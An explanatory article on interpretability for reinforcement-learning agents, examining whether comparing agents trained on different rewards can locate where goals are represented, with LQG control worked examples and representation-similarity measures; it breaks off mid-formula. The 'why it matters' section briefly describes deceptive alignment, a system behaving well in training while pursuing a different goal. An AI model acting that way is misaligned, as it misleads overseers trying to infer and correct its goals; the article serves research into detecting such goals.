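# Comparing agents trained on different rewards to find where goals are represented

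## The proposal and the assumptions it rests on

The subtraction strategy is a proposed interpretability method for finding where a neural network represents its goals. Researchers train several networks in the same environment, reward each one for something different, and look for what their internal workings have in common. The shared part presumably concerns the environment, since all the networks were trained in it. Researchers then subtract the shared part, and what remains, called the residue, is a candidate location for the goals.

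The networks in question come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent is whatever does the learning and acting, and the environment is everything it acts on. The agent's policy is its way of behaving: Sutton and Barto, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on reinforcement learning, describe it as a mapping from perceived situations to actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, which the designer of the training sets. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent at step $t$ has an internal state $z_t$, its policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t = \pi(z_t)$, and the environment sends back a new observation, which updates the internal state. Training pushes the policy towards the largest expected total reward,

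$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right],$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $R$ the reward function. $V_\pi$ is the value function. A reward scores a single step, while a value estimates everything still to come.

Deleting $R$ leaves a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) work with this object, called a controlled Markov process, in *General agents contain world models*. Two agents have the "same environment, different rewards" when they share this process and differ only in $R$.

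A small example will serve throughout. Picture a gridworld, a board of squares with walls that divide it into rooms. It contains blue keys, purple keys and a grey ball that rolls about at random. One agent earns a point for picking up a blue key, nothing for a purple one, and loses a point if it runs into the ball. A second agent plays on the same boards with the colours swapped. (The keys come from a project that trained a single network on two colours in alternation.)

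Each agent's policy is a neural network. The observation enters as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the function from inputs to activations is the representation at that layer. If the network has a memory, the activations also depend on earlier inputs. The earlier layers form the encoder, which turns observations into a representation, and the later layers form the controller, which turns the representation into actions. Where the encoder ends and the controller begins is partly the researcher's choice, because nothing in the network marks the border.

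Some of the information in the activations is about the board: where the walls are, how close the ball is, and which way it last rolled. These world-model features would be accurate and usable whatever the reward. A learned goal, by contrast, is what the trained agent's behaviour is directed at, including in situations unlike its training.

An agent can learn a goal that differs from the one it was rewarded for. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which during training was always somewhere in the 5×5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and headed for the top-right corner instead in others. The choice was not random, since a simple statistical model using three distances in each maze predicted with 82.4%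 accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent had learned some mixture of the two goals that depended on how near the cheese was, so knowing the reward is not enough to know what to look for inside the network.

### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the strategy runs as follows.

1. Agents trained in the same environment learn the same world-model features. This is false if a network keeps only the facts that its own reward makes useful, so that the blue agent carries no trace of where the purple keys are.
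2. Agents trained on different rewards acquire different learned goals. This is false if both agents settle on something the two rewards have in common, such as picking up keys of any colour.
3. Each learned goal is represented somewhere in the network, separably from the world-model features. This is false if the goal exists only in the way the weights turn facts into moves, or runs through everything the network computes.
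4. Nothing else differs systematically between the agents. This is false if, say, the blue keys tend to lie in more dangerous rooms, and the blue agent becomes better at dodging the ball.

Therefore the residue marks the goals.

The kind of error depends on which assumption fails. If the agents model the world differently or differ in skill, the residue left by the comparison will include those differences, and a researcher may mistake one of them for a goal. If the agents have acquired the same goal, or hold their goals in a form the comparison cannot detect, the residue will be empty or misleadingly small even though the agents have goals. An empty residue is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no goal.

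The fourth premise includes the word "systematically" because two agents trained on the same reward also differ if their training starts from different random numbers. The size of that difference is the seed baseline, and a residue is meaningful only if it exceeds this baseline. Subtraction also requires a way to match the numbers in one network's layer to those in the other's, because the seventeenth number in one has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other. In some linear control problems, a theorem called the separation principle makes the split between world and goal exact, but nothing guarantees an exact split in a trained network.

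### Why the location of a goal matters

*High-level interpretability* (2023) points out that a system might behave well during training while pursuing a different goal, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Its behaviour would then mislead anyone trying to infer that goal, which is why researchers are interested in looking for goals inside the system.

John Wentworth's post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposed the most ambitious use for such findings, which is to "just retarget the search". Wentworth made two assumptions. The first is that an advanced AI will end up with an internal concept for something we would be happy for it to pursue, such as what its user intends. The second is that training will produce a general-purpose search process inside the network that takes a target and works out how to reach it. If both hold, the plan is to find the concept,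 find the search process, and rewire the search process to aim at the concept.

In the gridworld, this would mean finding where the blue agent's network stores "blue", writing "purple" there, and leaving its knowledge of walls and balls unchanged. The subtraction strategy is a shortcut for finding that place. If the blue and purple agents differ only in the contents of one slot, comparing them should reveal the slot without requiring an understanding of the rest of the network.

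Wentworth thought retargeting was attractive mainly because it would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system pursues something other than its training objective. It would do so by letting engineers set the objective directly, though they would still have to choose the right one. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, but recommended it as a baseline for thinking about alignment.

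The second assumption drew most of the criticism in the comments under Wentworth's post. One commenter doubted that the systems we care about will contain a retargetable search, since search takes a lot of computation and training favours rules of thumb that take little. Another gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with many heuristics for winning. If its goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics would not help, and its tables of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, is a useful guide to any destination.

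This disagreement matters for the subtraction strategy even if nobody ever retargets anything. If Wentworth is right, the blue and purple agents share most of their skills, so the residue should be small and mostly about the target. If the critics are right, each agent has its own tricks for its own colour of key, so the residue will be large and consist mostly of skills.

### Whether agents share a model of the world

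Much of the first premise's appeal comes from a hypothesis about a different kind of system. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name alludes to Plato's cave, with images and text as the shadows and the networks recovering the reality that casts them.

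Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by listing the images whose representations lie closest to a given image in each network, then counting how many appear on both lists. Across 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Using pictures from Wikipedia paired with their captions, they also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representation of the captions resembled a vision model's representation of the pictures. The alignment between language and vision reached only 0.16 on a scale whose maximum is 1, and they left open whether that reflects strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, finding that agreement between local neighbourhoods survives a correction for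 model size but most of the apparent global convergence does not.

None of this concerned agents with different rewards, and one of the main explanations that Huh and colleagues give for convergence does not apply to an agent that only ever fetches blue keys. The explanation is that each additional task rules out some representations, which leaves few options for networks that must do many things. They also say that special-purpose systems might not converge, and that robotics has not yet shown the convergence seen in vision and language. The hypothesis therefore makes the first premise plausible for versatile agents but gives it rather little support for the simple ones on which researchers are most likely to try the strategy.

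A theorem gets closer to the case at hand. Richens and colleagues considered agents that take a goal as an input and can achieve sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, with a success rate never less than $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They proved that anyone with access to such an agent's policy can work out the environment's transition probabilities from it, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

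where $P$ is the true probability of the transition. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals, over and over with different pairs. What it chooses reveals which was likelier to succeed, and so reveals something about the environment. For an event that happens half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0$ and $n = 51$, the error is at most 0.1. The guarantee disappears for agents that care only about the very next step: even a perfect agent of that kind need not encode anything about the transition probabilities.

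In practice, the range of goals may not have to be wide. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports extracting an accurate world model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated robot arm to just four target positions. Agents that performed better tended to have better models.

Four goals is still more than the blue agent's one, though. The results also don't establish the premise, because they show that information about the world can be recovered from an agent's behavior, while the subtraction strategy needs two agents to hold that information in their activations in forms similar enough to cancel.

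Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, doubt that an agent has a neutral description of the world with a goal added on top. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. On their account, an agent's states group together experiences that are equivalent with respect to its goal, so description and goal arise together. Their proposal is theoretical and largely about biological minds, but if it holds for trained networks, the first and third premises both fail because there is no goal-free layer to remove.

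In the gridworld, the assumption that both agents represent the same facts would probably fail only in part. Both agents need to track the walls and the ball, but one would track blue keys closely and the other purple keys. Researchers would also look for the goal in how the networks represent keys, so they could easily mistake a feature that only encodes "blue key, two squares left" for a goal. A designer can reduce this risk by penalising each agent for picking up the wrong key, which gives both agents a reason to track both colours.

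### Whether the goals differ, and whether they have a place

Different rewards do not reliably produce different goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then offered them pairs of objects, many of which they had not seen before. The agents' preferences were fairly coherent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object predicted which one the agent would choose more often. But shape tended to influence those preferences more than colour did. An agent rewarded for red crosses and one rewarded for black crosses could therefore both seek crosses, and a comparison of the two would miss most of their goal because they share it.

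This finding is less of a concern for the key example. Brown and Young drew it from agents whose training mazes held only the rewarded object, so the agents never had to choose by colour. In the key example, every board has both blue and purple keys, so an agent that ignores colour loses points. A second finding is harder to design around. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then on another, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Agents with different training histories can therefore have different goals even when their latest reward is identical.

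The third premise depends on what it means for a goal to be "represented". *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* (2024) usefully defines an internal objective as information about the target that the agent's internals use to distinguish actions that lead there from actions that don't. The blue agent could satisfy this definition in two ways. It might have a variable that holds "blue", which a general route-finder reads, or its controller might have weights that connect "blue key ahead" to "step forward". In the second case there is no variable to find, and the two agents' encoders could match perfectly, with the whole difference in their controllers' weights.

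There is some evidence for each. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of their maze network tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing those channels' activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at a key junction in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a new spot. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also have represented the goal.

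*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a less encouraging case, an agent that played Craftax, a survival game modelled on Minecraft. Probes, small models that read a chosen variable from a network's activations, were trained to detect the agent's current goal. They did no better than probes given only the raw observation. Small sets of weights did seem tied to particular goals, which looks more like the second arrangement than the first.

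Some doubt that there is always a fact about whether an agent has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both behavioural and mechanistic ways of detecting goals, and asks how one would distinguish having a goal from merely having the possibility of achieving it. The subtraction strategy can't settle this, because finding a difference between two networks doesn't show that the difference steers behaviour the way a goal would.

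Careful experimental design can partly secure the fourth premise, by using the same boards, network size and length of training, and several random seeds for each reward. But agents in reinforcement learning generate their own training data, so different rewards lead to different data. Once the blue agent begins to succeed, it spends its time on the routes to blue keys, and its network adapts to what it meets there, while the purple agent spends its time elsewhere on the same boards. A researcher can later show both networks the same recorded observations, which makes the comparison fair at the moment of measurement but doesn't undo the differences in what they were trained on.

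## A linear control problem where subtraction works exactly

The separation principle comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering things like aircraft and chemical reactors. It applies to linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a problem simple enough that the best possible agent has a known formula. We know from the formula which parts of the agent concern the world and which concern the goal, so LQG is a good test of whether subtraction finds the goal parts.

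Picture a boat that has to hold its position over a mark. Currents push it about at random, a satellite receiver reports its position with some error, and the engine can push it back at the price of some fuel. In the notation of control theory, the state $x_t$ is where the boat is, the action $u_t$ is the engine's push, and the observation $y_t$ is the receiver's reading:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t.$$

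The disturbances $w_t$ and $v_t$ are independent Gaussian noise with variances $W$ and $V$. In place of a reward there is a cost, which is a reward with its sign flipped. The agent minimises the long-run average of

$$x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t,$$

where $Q$ is the penalty for straying from the mark and $R$ is the price of fuel. For a boat on a line all these letters stand for single numbers, but the same equations hold when they are matrices and the state has many components. Two agents with the same $A, B, C, W$ and $V$ but a different $Q$ or $R$ are in the same environment with different rewards.

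### Where the cost enters

The optimal policy estimates the state and then acts on the estimate. The estimating part is the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate $z_t$. At each step it predicts where the boat should now be, compares the prediction with the new reading, and corrects itself by some fraction of the discrepancy:

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t + L\big(y_{t+1} - C(A z_t + B u_t)\big).$$

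The Kalman gain $L$ sets the size of the correction. The acting part is a single multiplication, $u_t = -K z_t$, where $K$ is the feedback gain. So the filter is the encoder and the feedback gain is the controller. (Control theorists usually call the whole policy a controller, which is a different use of the word.)

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, give the formulas for both gains. Each depends on a matrix that solves what control theorists call a Riccati equation. For the filter,

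$$S = A\big(S - SC^\top(CSC^\top+V)^{-1}CS\big)A^\top + W, \qquad L = SC^\top(CSC^\top+V)^{-1},$$

and for the feedback gain,

$$P = A^\top\big(P - PB(B^\top PB+R)^{-1}B^\top P\big)A + Q, \qquad K = (B^\top PB+R)^{-1}B^\top PA.$$

The filter's equations don't contain $Q$ or $R$, and the equations for the feedback gain don't contain $C$, $W$ or $V$. Because the filter depends only on the dynamics and the noise, and the gain only on the dynamics and the cost, an engineer can design each without knowing the other. This is called the separation principle.

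An agent's goal makes no difference to how it should estimate the boat's position, because the agent knows its own actions. A push from the engine moves the boat and the predicted position by the same amount, so the push cancels out of the estimation error. The remaining error comes only from the currents and the receiver noise, which are the same however the agent steers.

Separation doesn't require Gaussian noise or even linear dynamics. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) argues that many early proofs took shortcuts, and its rigorous version extends to non-Gaussian noise. According to *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), whether separation applies depends mainly on the information the agent has at each decision. For quite general systems, the principle holds if the "estimate" is a full probability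 distribution over states, given everything observed so far. That distribution depends only on the dynamics and the history, so in principle all agents in one environment could use the same encoder. In the linear Gaussian case, the agent can act on a short list of numbers instead of the full distribution, and those numbers are a linear function of the history.

### Two boats' worth of arithmetic

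In this example, $A$, $B$, $C$, $W$, $V$ and $Q$ all equal 1, and two agents differ only in $R$, the penalty on fuel use. The low-penalty agent has $R = 1$ and the high-penalty agent has $R = 10$.

The filter's equation reduces to $S^2 = S + 1$, so $S = 1.618$ and $L = S/(S+1) = 0.618$. This holds for both agents. The other equation reduces to $P^2 = P + R$, with $K = P/(P+R)$. At $R = 1$ that gives $P = 1.618$ and $K = 0.618$, while at $R = 10$ it gives $P = 3.702$ and $K = 0.270$. Both agents therefore update their estimates by the same rule,

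$$z_{t+1} = 0.382\,(z_t + u_t) + 0.618\,y_{t+1},$$

and then one cancels 62% of the estimated distance from the mark while the other, to save fuel, cancels 27%.

Subtraction works exactly here because the encoders are identical, so the residue is just the difference between the gains, 0.618 and 0.270. The residue shows where the goal makes a difference, but it doesn't describe the goal. A researcher who knows the dynamics can calculate the ratio of the penalties from each gain, because in this example $R/Q = (1-K)/K^2$, which gives 1 for the cheap-fuel agent and 10 for the other. They can't recover $Q$ and $R$ separately, since doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. They need the dynamics because the gain depends on both what the agent is penalised for and how well its engine works.

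The difference is even simpler when only the destination changes. If a third agent is penalized for its distance from a point 5 units up the line, with $R = 1$, its best policy is $u_t = -0.618\,(z_t - 5)$, or $-0.618\,z_t + 3.09$. It has the same filter and gain as the cheap-fuel agent, plus one constant. That constant is the kind of slot Wentworth hoped to find and overwrite.

### Why the agents need the same history

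Even in this ideal case, a careless comparison would report a difference between the encoders. Suppose a researcher lets each agent steer its own boat and records its internal state. Under its own policy, an agent's estimate follows $z_{t+1} = (1-K)z_t$ plus a random correction whose variance works out at 1, so the variance of the estimate settles at

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-K)^2}.$$

That is about 1.17 for the cheap-fuel agent and 2.14 for the costly-fuel agent. The second is nearly twice the first, although the two filters are identical. The costly-fuel agent lets its boat wander further, so its filter outputs larger distances.

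The remedy is to feed both agents the same recorded history, and the history has to include the actions. Say both agents hold an estimate of 2, the recorded push is −1.236 and the next reading is 1.5. Both filters then move to 1.22. But many networks never receive their own past actions as an input. An agent built that way has to work out what it did from its own internal state, and its update rule becomes

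$$z_{t+1} = (1-L)(1-K)\,z_t + L\,y_{t+1}.$$

Now the feedback gain is inside the encoder. The weight on the old estimate is 0.146 for the cheap-fuel agent and 0.279 for the other, so the same starting estimate and the same reading lead to new estimates of 1.22 and 1.48. Each update assumes that the boat made the move that agent would have chosen. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (Zheng, Tang and Li, 2021) gives the general continuous-time solution, which has the same mixing. Its internal state evolves according to $A - BK - LC$, a single matrix that contains both gains. So whether the goal shows up only in the controller depends partly on how the network is wired.

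### Moving the difference into the encoder

A second problem survives even when the histories match. Nothing obliges an agent to store its estimate in the units a researcher would choose. Let the costly-fuel agent store $0.437\,z_t$ in place of $z_t$, and enlarge its readout weight to compensate. It behaves exactly as before in every situation, but its weights look like this:

| | Cheap fuel | Costly fuel | Costly fuel, rescaled |
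|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's weight on a new reading | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.270 |
| Controller's weight on the internal state | 0.618 | 0.270 | 0.618 |

After the rescaling, the controllers match and the encoders differ. Someone comparing the weights would conclude that the two agents have the same goal but perceive the world differently. Putting the readout weight of 0.618 into the formula for $R/Q$ would incorrectly give 1, the other agent's goal.

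A similar ambiguity appears in a related problem from *On the Optimization Landscape of Dynamic Output Feedback Linear Quadratic Control* (2022), where the best policies form a curve, with encoder weight $0.703\,T$ and controller weight $-0.944/T$ for any nonzero $T$. With $n$ state variables, the ambiguity grows from a single scaling factor to any invertible $n \times n$ matrix. The matrix can rotate, mix and stretch the variables, provided the controller undoes its effect. Zheng and colleagues proved that the optimal policies without redundant parts form a surface of $n^2$ dimensions, and that any two points on it differ only by such a change of coordinates. Training that descends to this surface could stop anywhere on it, depending on where it began.

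A researcher can recover the sensible answer by matching the internal states before comparing the controllers. Running both agents on the same history gives the factor that converts one internal state into the other, which here is 0.437. Expressing both controllers in the same units then gives 0.618 against 0.270 again. Matching the states first is a choice to treat two encoders as the same if some fixed linear map converts one into the other, and to count any remaining difference as a difference between the agents. This convention is reasonable because such a map neither adds nor removes information about the boat, but the behaviour alone is equally consistent with matching the controllers and attributing the difference to the encoders. For trained networks, researchers have to fit the map from data.

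### Recovering the shared encoder from several agents

So far the filter has been known in advance. In *Imitation and Transfer Learning for LQG Control*, Guo, Al Makdah and colleagues (2023) showed how to extract it from recordings of experts when the dynamics, noise and costs are all unknown. This is the closest thing there is to a worked proof of the subtraction strategy. Each expert acts optimally in the same system under a different cost. The recordings contain only actions and observations, so the method doesn't use the experts' internal states.

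The method first removes the policy's memory. An optimal policy carries its estimate forward indefinitely, but its next action is also a fixed linear function of its last $n$ actions and last $n$ observations, where $n$ is the number of state variables. If $h$ is the vector of those actions and observations, expert $i$'s next action is $G_i h$ for some matrix $G_i$. Ordinary regression finds $G_i$ from a long enough recording.

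Guo and colleagues then proved that every one of these matrices factors in the same way:

$$G_i = K_i\, L_{\text{est}}.$$

$L_{\text{est}}$ depends on the dynamics and the noise, and is the same for all experts. It condenses the history into $n + m$ numbers, where $m$ is the number of separate actions. $K_i$ is expert $i$'s feedback gain beside an identity matrix, and only $K_i$ depends on the cost. Toso, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Multitask LQG Control*, use a similar factorisation, in which a matrix that depends on the system but not the cost turns the history into the Kalman estimate. They also study tasks that differ in both system and cost. These tasks have no common factor, and a single policy for all of them will generally do worse than the best policy for each.

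Regression gives the products $G_i$ without the factors, and the next step separates them. It uses the kernel of a matrix, which Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes as the directions that a linear map removes. For an expert, the kernel of $G_i$ contains every change to the history that would make no difference to its next action. Some of these changes make no difference because $L_{\text{est}}$ discards them, and they are in every expert's kernel. Others get through $L_{\text{est}}$ and then happen not to matter under that expert's cost. To isolate the ones that $L_{\text{est}}$ discards, keep only the changes that every expert ignores:

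$$\ker(L_{\text{est}}) = \bigcap_{i} \ker(G_i).$$

This works if the tasks are diverse enough that the kernels of the $K_i$ intersect only at zero. If all the experts ignore a change $h$, then $K_i L_{\text{est}} h = 0$ for every $i$, so $L_{\text{est}} h$ is in the kernel of every $K_i$. The only such vector is zero, so $L_{\text{est}} h = 0$, which means $L_{\text{est}}$ already discards $h$.

Guo and colleagues tried it on a model of a batch reactor, a vessel for chemical reactions, with four state variables, one action and one observation, so the history vector has eight entries. A single expert maps those eight numbers to one, so seven of the eight dimensions have no effect on its output. With five experts trained on different costs, only three dimensions affect none of the outputs, which leaves the five that $L_{\text{est}}$ should keep. The policy for a new cost, quite different from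 the five used to find the encoder, was an exact combination of those five dimensions.

In this procedure, "removing what the agents share" means discarding what all the experts ignore and pooling what any of them uses. A shared encoder recovered from one expert would have a single dimension, and each additional expert can add another, up to $n + m$. With too few rewards, or rewards that are too alike, the encoder would leave out part of the world. Five costs that were multiples of each other would be no better than one, since all five experts would behave identically. In the reactor, comparing just two agents would not be enough. For generic costs, Guo and colleagues expect $n + m$ tasks to suffice, which for a system with a hundred state variables and one action would mean 101 differently rewarded agents.

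The kernel determines $L_{\text{est}}$ only up to a choice of coordinates for the five-dimensional space the encoder keeps. The true encoder equals the recovered one multiplied by some unknown invertible matrix $P$, and each recovered controller is $K_i P$. This is a milder form of the ambiguity in the boat example. Because the method builds one encoder for all the experts, they share the same $P$, and their controllers remain comparable with one another. Networks trained separately would each have their own $P$. Even with a shared $P$, individual entries of the recovered controllers can't be interpreted, because $P$ mixes the original coordinates. Two experts differ only in the entries of $K_i$ that hold the feedback gain, but that difference may be spread over all the entries of $K_i P$.

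Reusing the encoder reduces the data needed to learn a new task. Learning a policy from scratch takes an expert recording of $n(l+2)-1$ steps, where $l$ is the number of observed quantities. Once the encoder is known, only the new task's controller has to be fitted, and $2n+m-1$ steps are enough. For the reactor, this is 8 steps instead of 11. With one action and two observed quantities, the number of steps falls by about half, for example from 39 to 20 when there are ten state variables. Full-length recordings must still be collected first for all the earlier tasks.

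The proof covers systems with one action. With several actions, many different matrices $G_i$ fit the same recording. Guo and colleagues offer two workarounds, which converged on the right encoder in a two-action version of the reactor, but they did not prove that this always happens. The experts must also be exactly optimal, which is hard for a trained network to achieve. Agents with different small errors would have slightly different kernels, and even slightly misaligned kernels can have far too little in common. A researcher would therefore have to decide how close an agent must come to ignoring something for it to count as ignored.

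### When the agents need not share anything

Guo and colleagues also assume that each cost depends, directly or indirectly, on every part of the state. Without this condition, called cost observability, the first premise of the subtraction strategy can fail completely.

An earlier instalment of the work on cost-driven learning, by Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, explains the condition in terms of what an agent would pay if it did nothing. Switch off the noise and the engine, start from some state other than zero, and add up the cost over the next several steps. The system is cost-observable if the total is always positive. For a system whose dynamics and cost stay the same over time, that means the matrix

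$$\bar{Q} = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} (A^t)^\top Q\, A^t$$

is positive definite for some number of steps $k$.

The sum over several steps is there to catch indirect effects. Give the boat a velocity as well as a position, and penalise only the position. A boat that is on the mark but moving costs nothing at this instant, yet it will be off the mark a moment later. With position and velocity as the two state variables and a position that grows by the velocity at each step,

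$$Q = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \bar{Q} = Q + A^\top Q A = \begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

$Q$ puts no weight on velocity, but $\bar{Q}$ is positive definite after only two steps. An agent rewarded only for its position therefore has to track its velocity too, which supports the idea that different rewards lead to the same model of the world.

The bad case is a variable that never affects the cost, directly or indirectly. Suppose one system contains a red boat and a green boat on separate lakes, each with its own engine, receiver and currents. Each boat also drifts back towards its mark by itself, covering a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, so leaving it alone does no harm. The red agent's cost includes only the red boat's distance from its mark, the green agent's includes only the green boat's, and both add a fuel term with weight $R = 1$.

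The Kalman filter formulas are still the same for both agents and produce estimates of both boats. But the red agent's feedback gain is 0.538 for the red boat and exactly zero for the green one, so its estimate of the green boat never affects its actions. It can delete that estimate and stay optimal, and the green agent can do the same with the red boat. This leaves each agent with what Zheng and colleagues call a minimal controller, in which the inputs can influence every part of the internal state and every part of the internal state influences the actions. Each controller stores one number, the estimated position of the red boat for the red agent and of the green boat for the green agent.

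These two agents share an environment but represent none of the same things. If a researcher runs both on the same recording, made with the engines firing at random, their internal states will be uncorrelated. Subtraction then removes nothing, so the residue is each agent's whole representation. In the red agent, that residue is an estimate of where the red boat is. This estimate is a world-model feature that the other agent lacks, not a goal. It is still a clue to the goal, because the red agent was under no pressure to track the red boat and presumably did so for a reason.

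This example is consistent with the separation principle, which guarantees only that agents with different costs *can* use the same encoder without losing anything, not that they will. Pooling the two agents as Guo and colleagues do would produce an encoder that covers both boats, but neither agent would contain that encoder.

Giving each agent some stake in what the other is rewarded for, as suggested earlier for the keys, would in theory fix this, however small the stake. If the red agent is also penalized for the green boat's distance, at a hundredth of the weight given to the red boat's, the system becomes cost-observable and the best policy tracks both boats. But the gain on the green boat is then only 0.038, and ignoring that boat altogether would raise the total penalty by less than half a percent, so a trained network could easily end up ignoring it. The designer's penalty for the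 wrong key would likewise have to be large enough that a network would learn to take it into account.

Cost observability also doesn't fully determine what an agent needs to track, because a variable that has no effect on the cost can still be evidence about one that does. For example, an agent penalised only for its speed, with a receiver that reports only position, has to keep an estimate of its position to work out how fast it is going. This doesn't happen with the two lakes, because the green boat carries no information about the red one.

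What an agent represents also depends on how it learned. Tian and colleagues sort methods of learning a representation by what the network has to predict. Predicting observations tends to recover the whole state, predicting actions the parts relevant to control, and predicting costs the parts relevant to the cost. Red and green agents also trained to predict both receivers' readings would probably track both boats. Agents trained only on their own rewards have less need to track both. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, argue that a representation should ideally discard whatever the task doesn't need.

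Costs can also shape an encoder that discards no information. Tian and colleagues proved that an agent can learn a near-optimal LQG policy from a representation trained only to predict costs, but this representation recovers the state multiplied by $\bar{Q}^{1/2}$, up to a rotation or reflection. The red agent, which has a small stake in the green boat, therefore records the red boat's position on a scale ten times larger than the green boat's. The green agent has the opposite stakes and does the reverse. Both agents represent the two lakes completely and accurately, and an invertible matrix converts one representation into the other exactly. But on a recording in which both boats wander equally far, about 99% of the variance in each agent's representation comes from the boat of its own color.

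## Measuring how similar two agents' representations are

The red and green agents can count as similar or different, depending on the measure. Each agent tracks both boats but records its own boat on a scale ten times larger. One standard measure scores the pair at 1, the maximum, and another scores it at 0.02. Both scores are correct by their measures' definitions, so a researcher has to decide which differences should count before looking for a residue.

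### From recordings to a score

To compare two agents, a researcher shows both the same set of inputs, such as 1,000 gridworld boards. If the agents have memory, each input must be a recorded history that includes actions. The researcher then picks a layer and records its activations in two tables, $X$ for one agent and $Y$ for the other, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The rows of the two tables correspond, but the columns do not. The researcher then uses a formula to compute a similarity score from the two tables.

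Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two agents with different learning algorithms in a labyrinth small enough to list every state. They recorded activations for every state at several layers and subtracted the average. They then computed how similar each network's activations were between pairs of states, before and after training. Because they used every state, neither agent's behavior determined which states were compared.

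In larger environments the researcher has to compare agents on a sample of inputs, and the choice of sample affects the result. *PRISM* (2026) compares a language model before and after an extra stage of training, using CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1 defined below. At the last layer, the similarity between the two versions was about 0.63 on maths problems and 0.89 on Wikipedia text.

The similarity between two agents can also depend on which layer is compared. In an agent that estimated the value of each action, *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) found that the first three layers had CKA close to 1 with one another, while the last two had CKA close to 0 with the earlier ones. Two agents could easily match at one depth and differ at another. In a network like this, the output layer is a poor place to look for a goal, because agents trained on different rewards estimate different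 total rewards and should differ there anyway.

### What each measure treats as the same

All the measures below ignore constant shifts in activation, because they either subtract each neuron's average over the inputs or depend only on distances between the activations for different inputs. They therefore miss a goal that is represented only as a constant activation. For example, an agent that has only ever fetched blue keys might represent "blue" as an activation that its route-finder uses and that is the same on every board.

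Flipping the sign of a feature also leaves every measure unchanged. For example, each agent might have a feature that is positive when the nearest key is the colour that agent seeks and negative when it is the other colour. On any board with a key, the feature's value in the blue agent is the negative of its value in the purple agent. The agents have opposite preferences, but if the rest of their representations match, every measure gives them a perfect score.

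Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one table runs out of dimensions. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation of the $i$-th pair and $p$ is the number of columns in the narrower table, a common summary is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2.$$

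This score stays the same under any invertible linear map, so it follows the convention for matching states in the boat example. The red and green agents score 1, so the score does not detect the tenfold stretch, which was the only trace of the goal in each agent's encoder.

CCA also needs many inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that a measure with this invariance can't tell representations apart once they have at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. With 1,000 boards and 1,000 independent neurons, CCA would give a perfect score when comparing an agent's activations with random numbers. Two variants reduce the problem by favoring directions with more variance. SVCCA discards low-variance directions before running CCA, and PWCCA gives them less weight. Either variant could hide a goal feature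 that varies only a little.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. With the average of each column already subtracted,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

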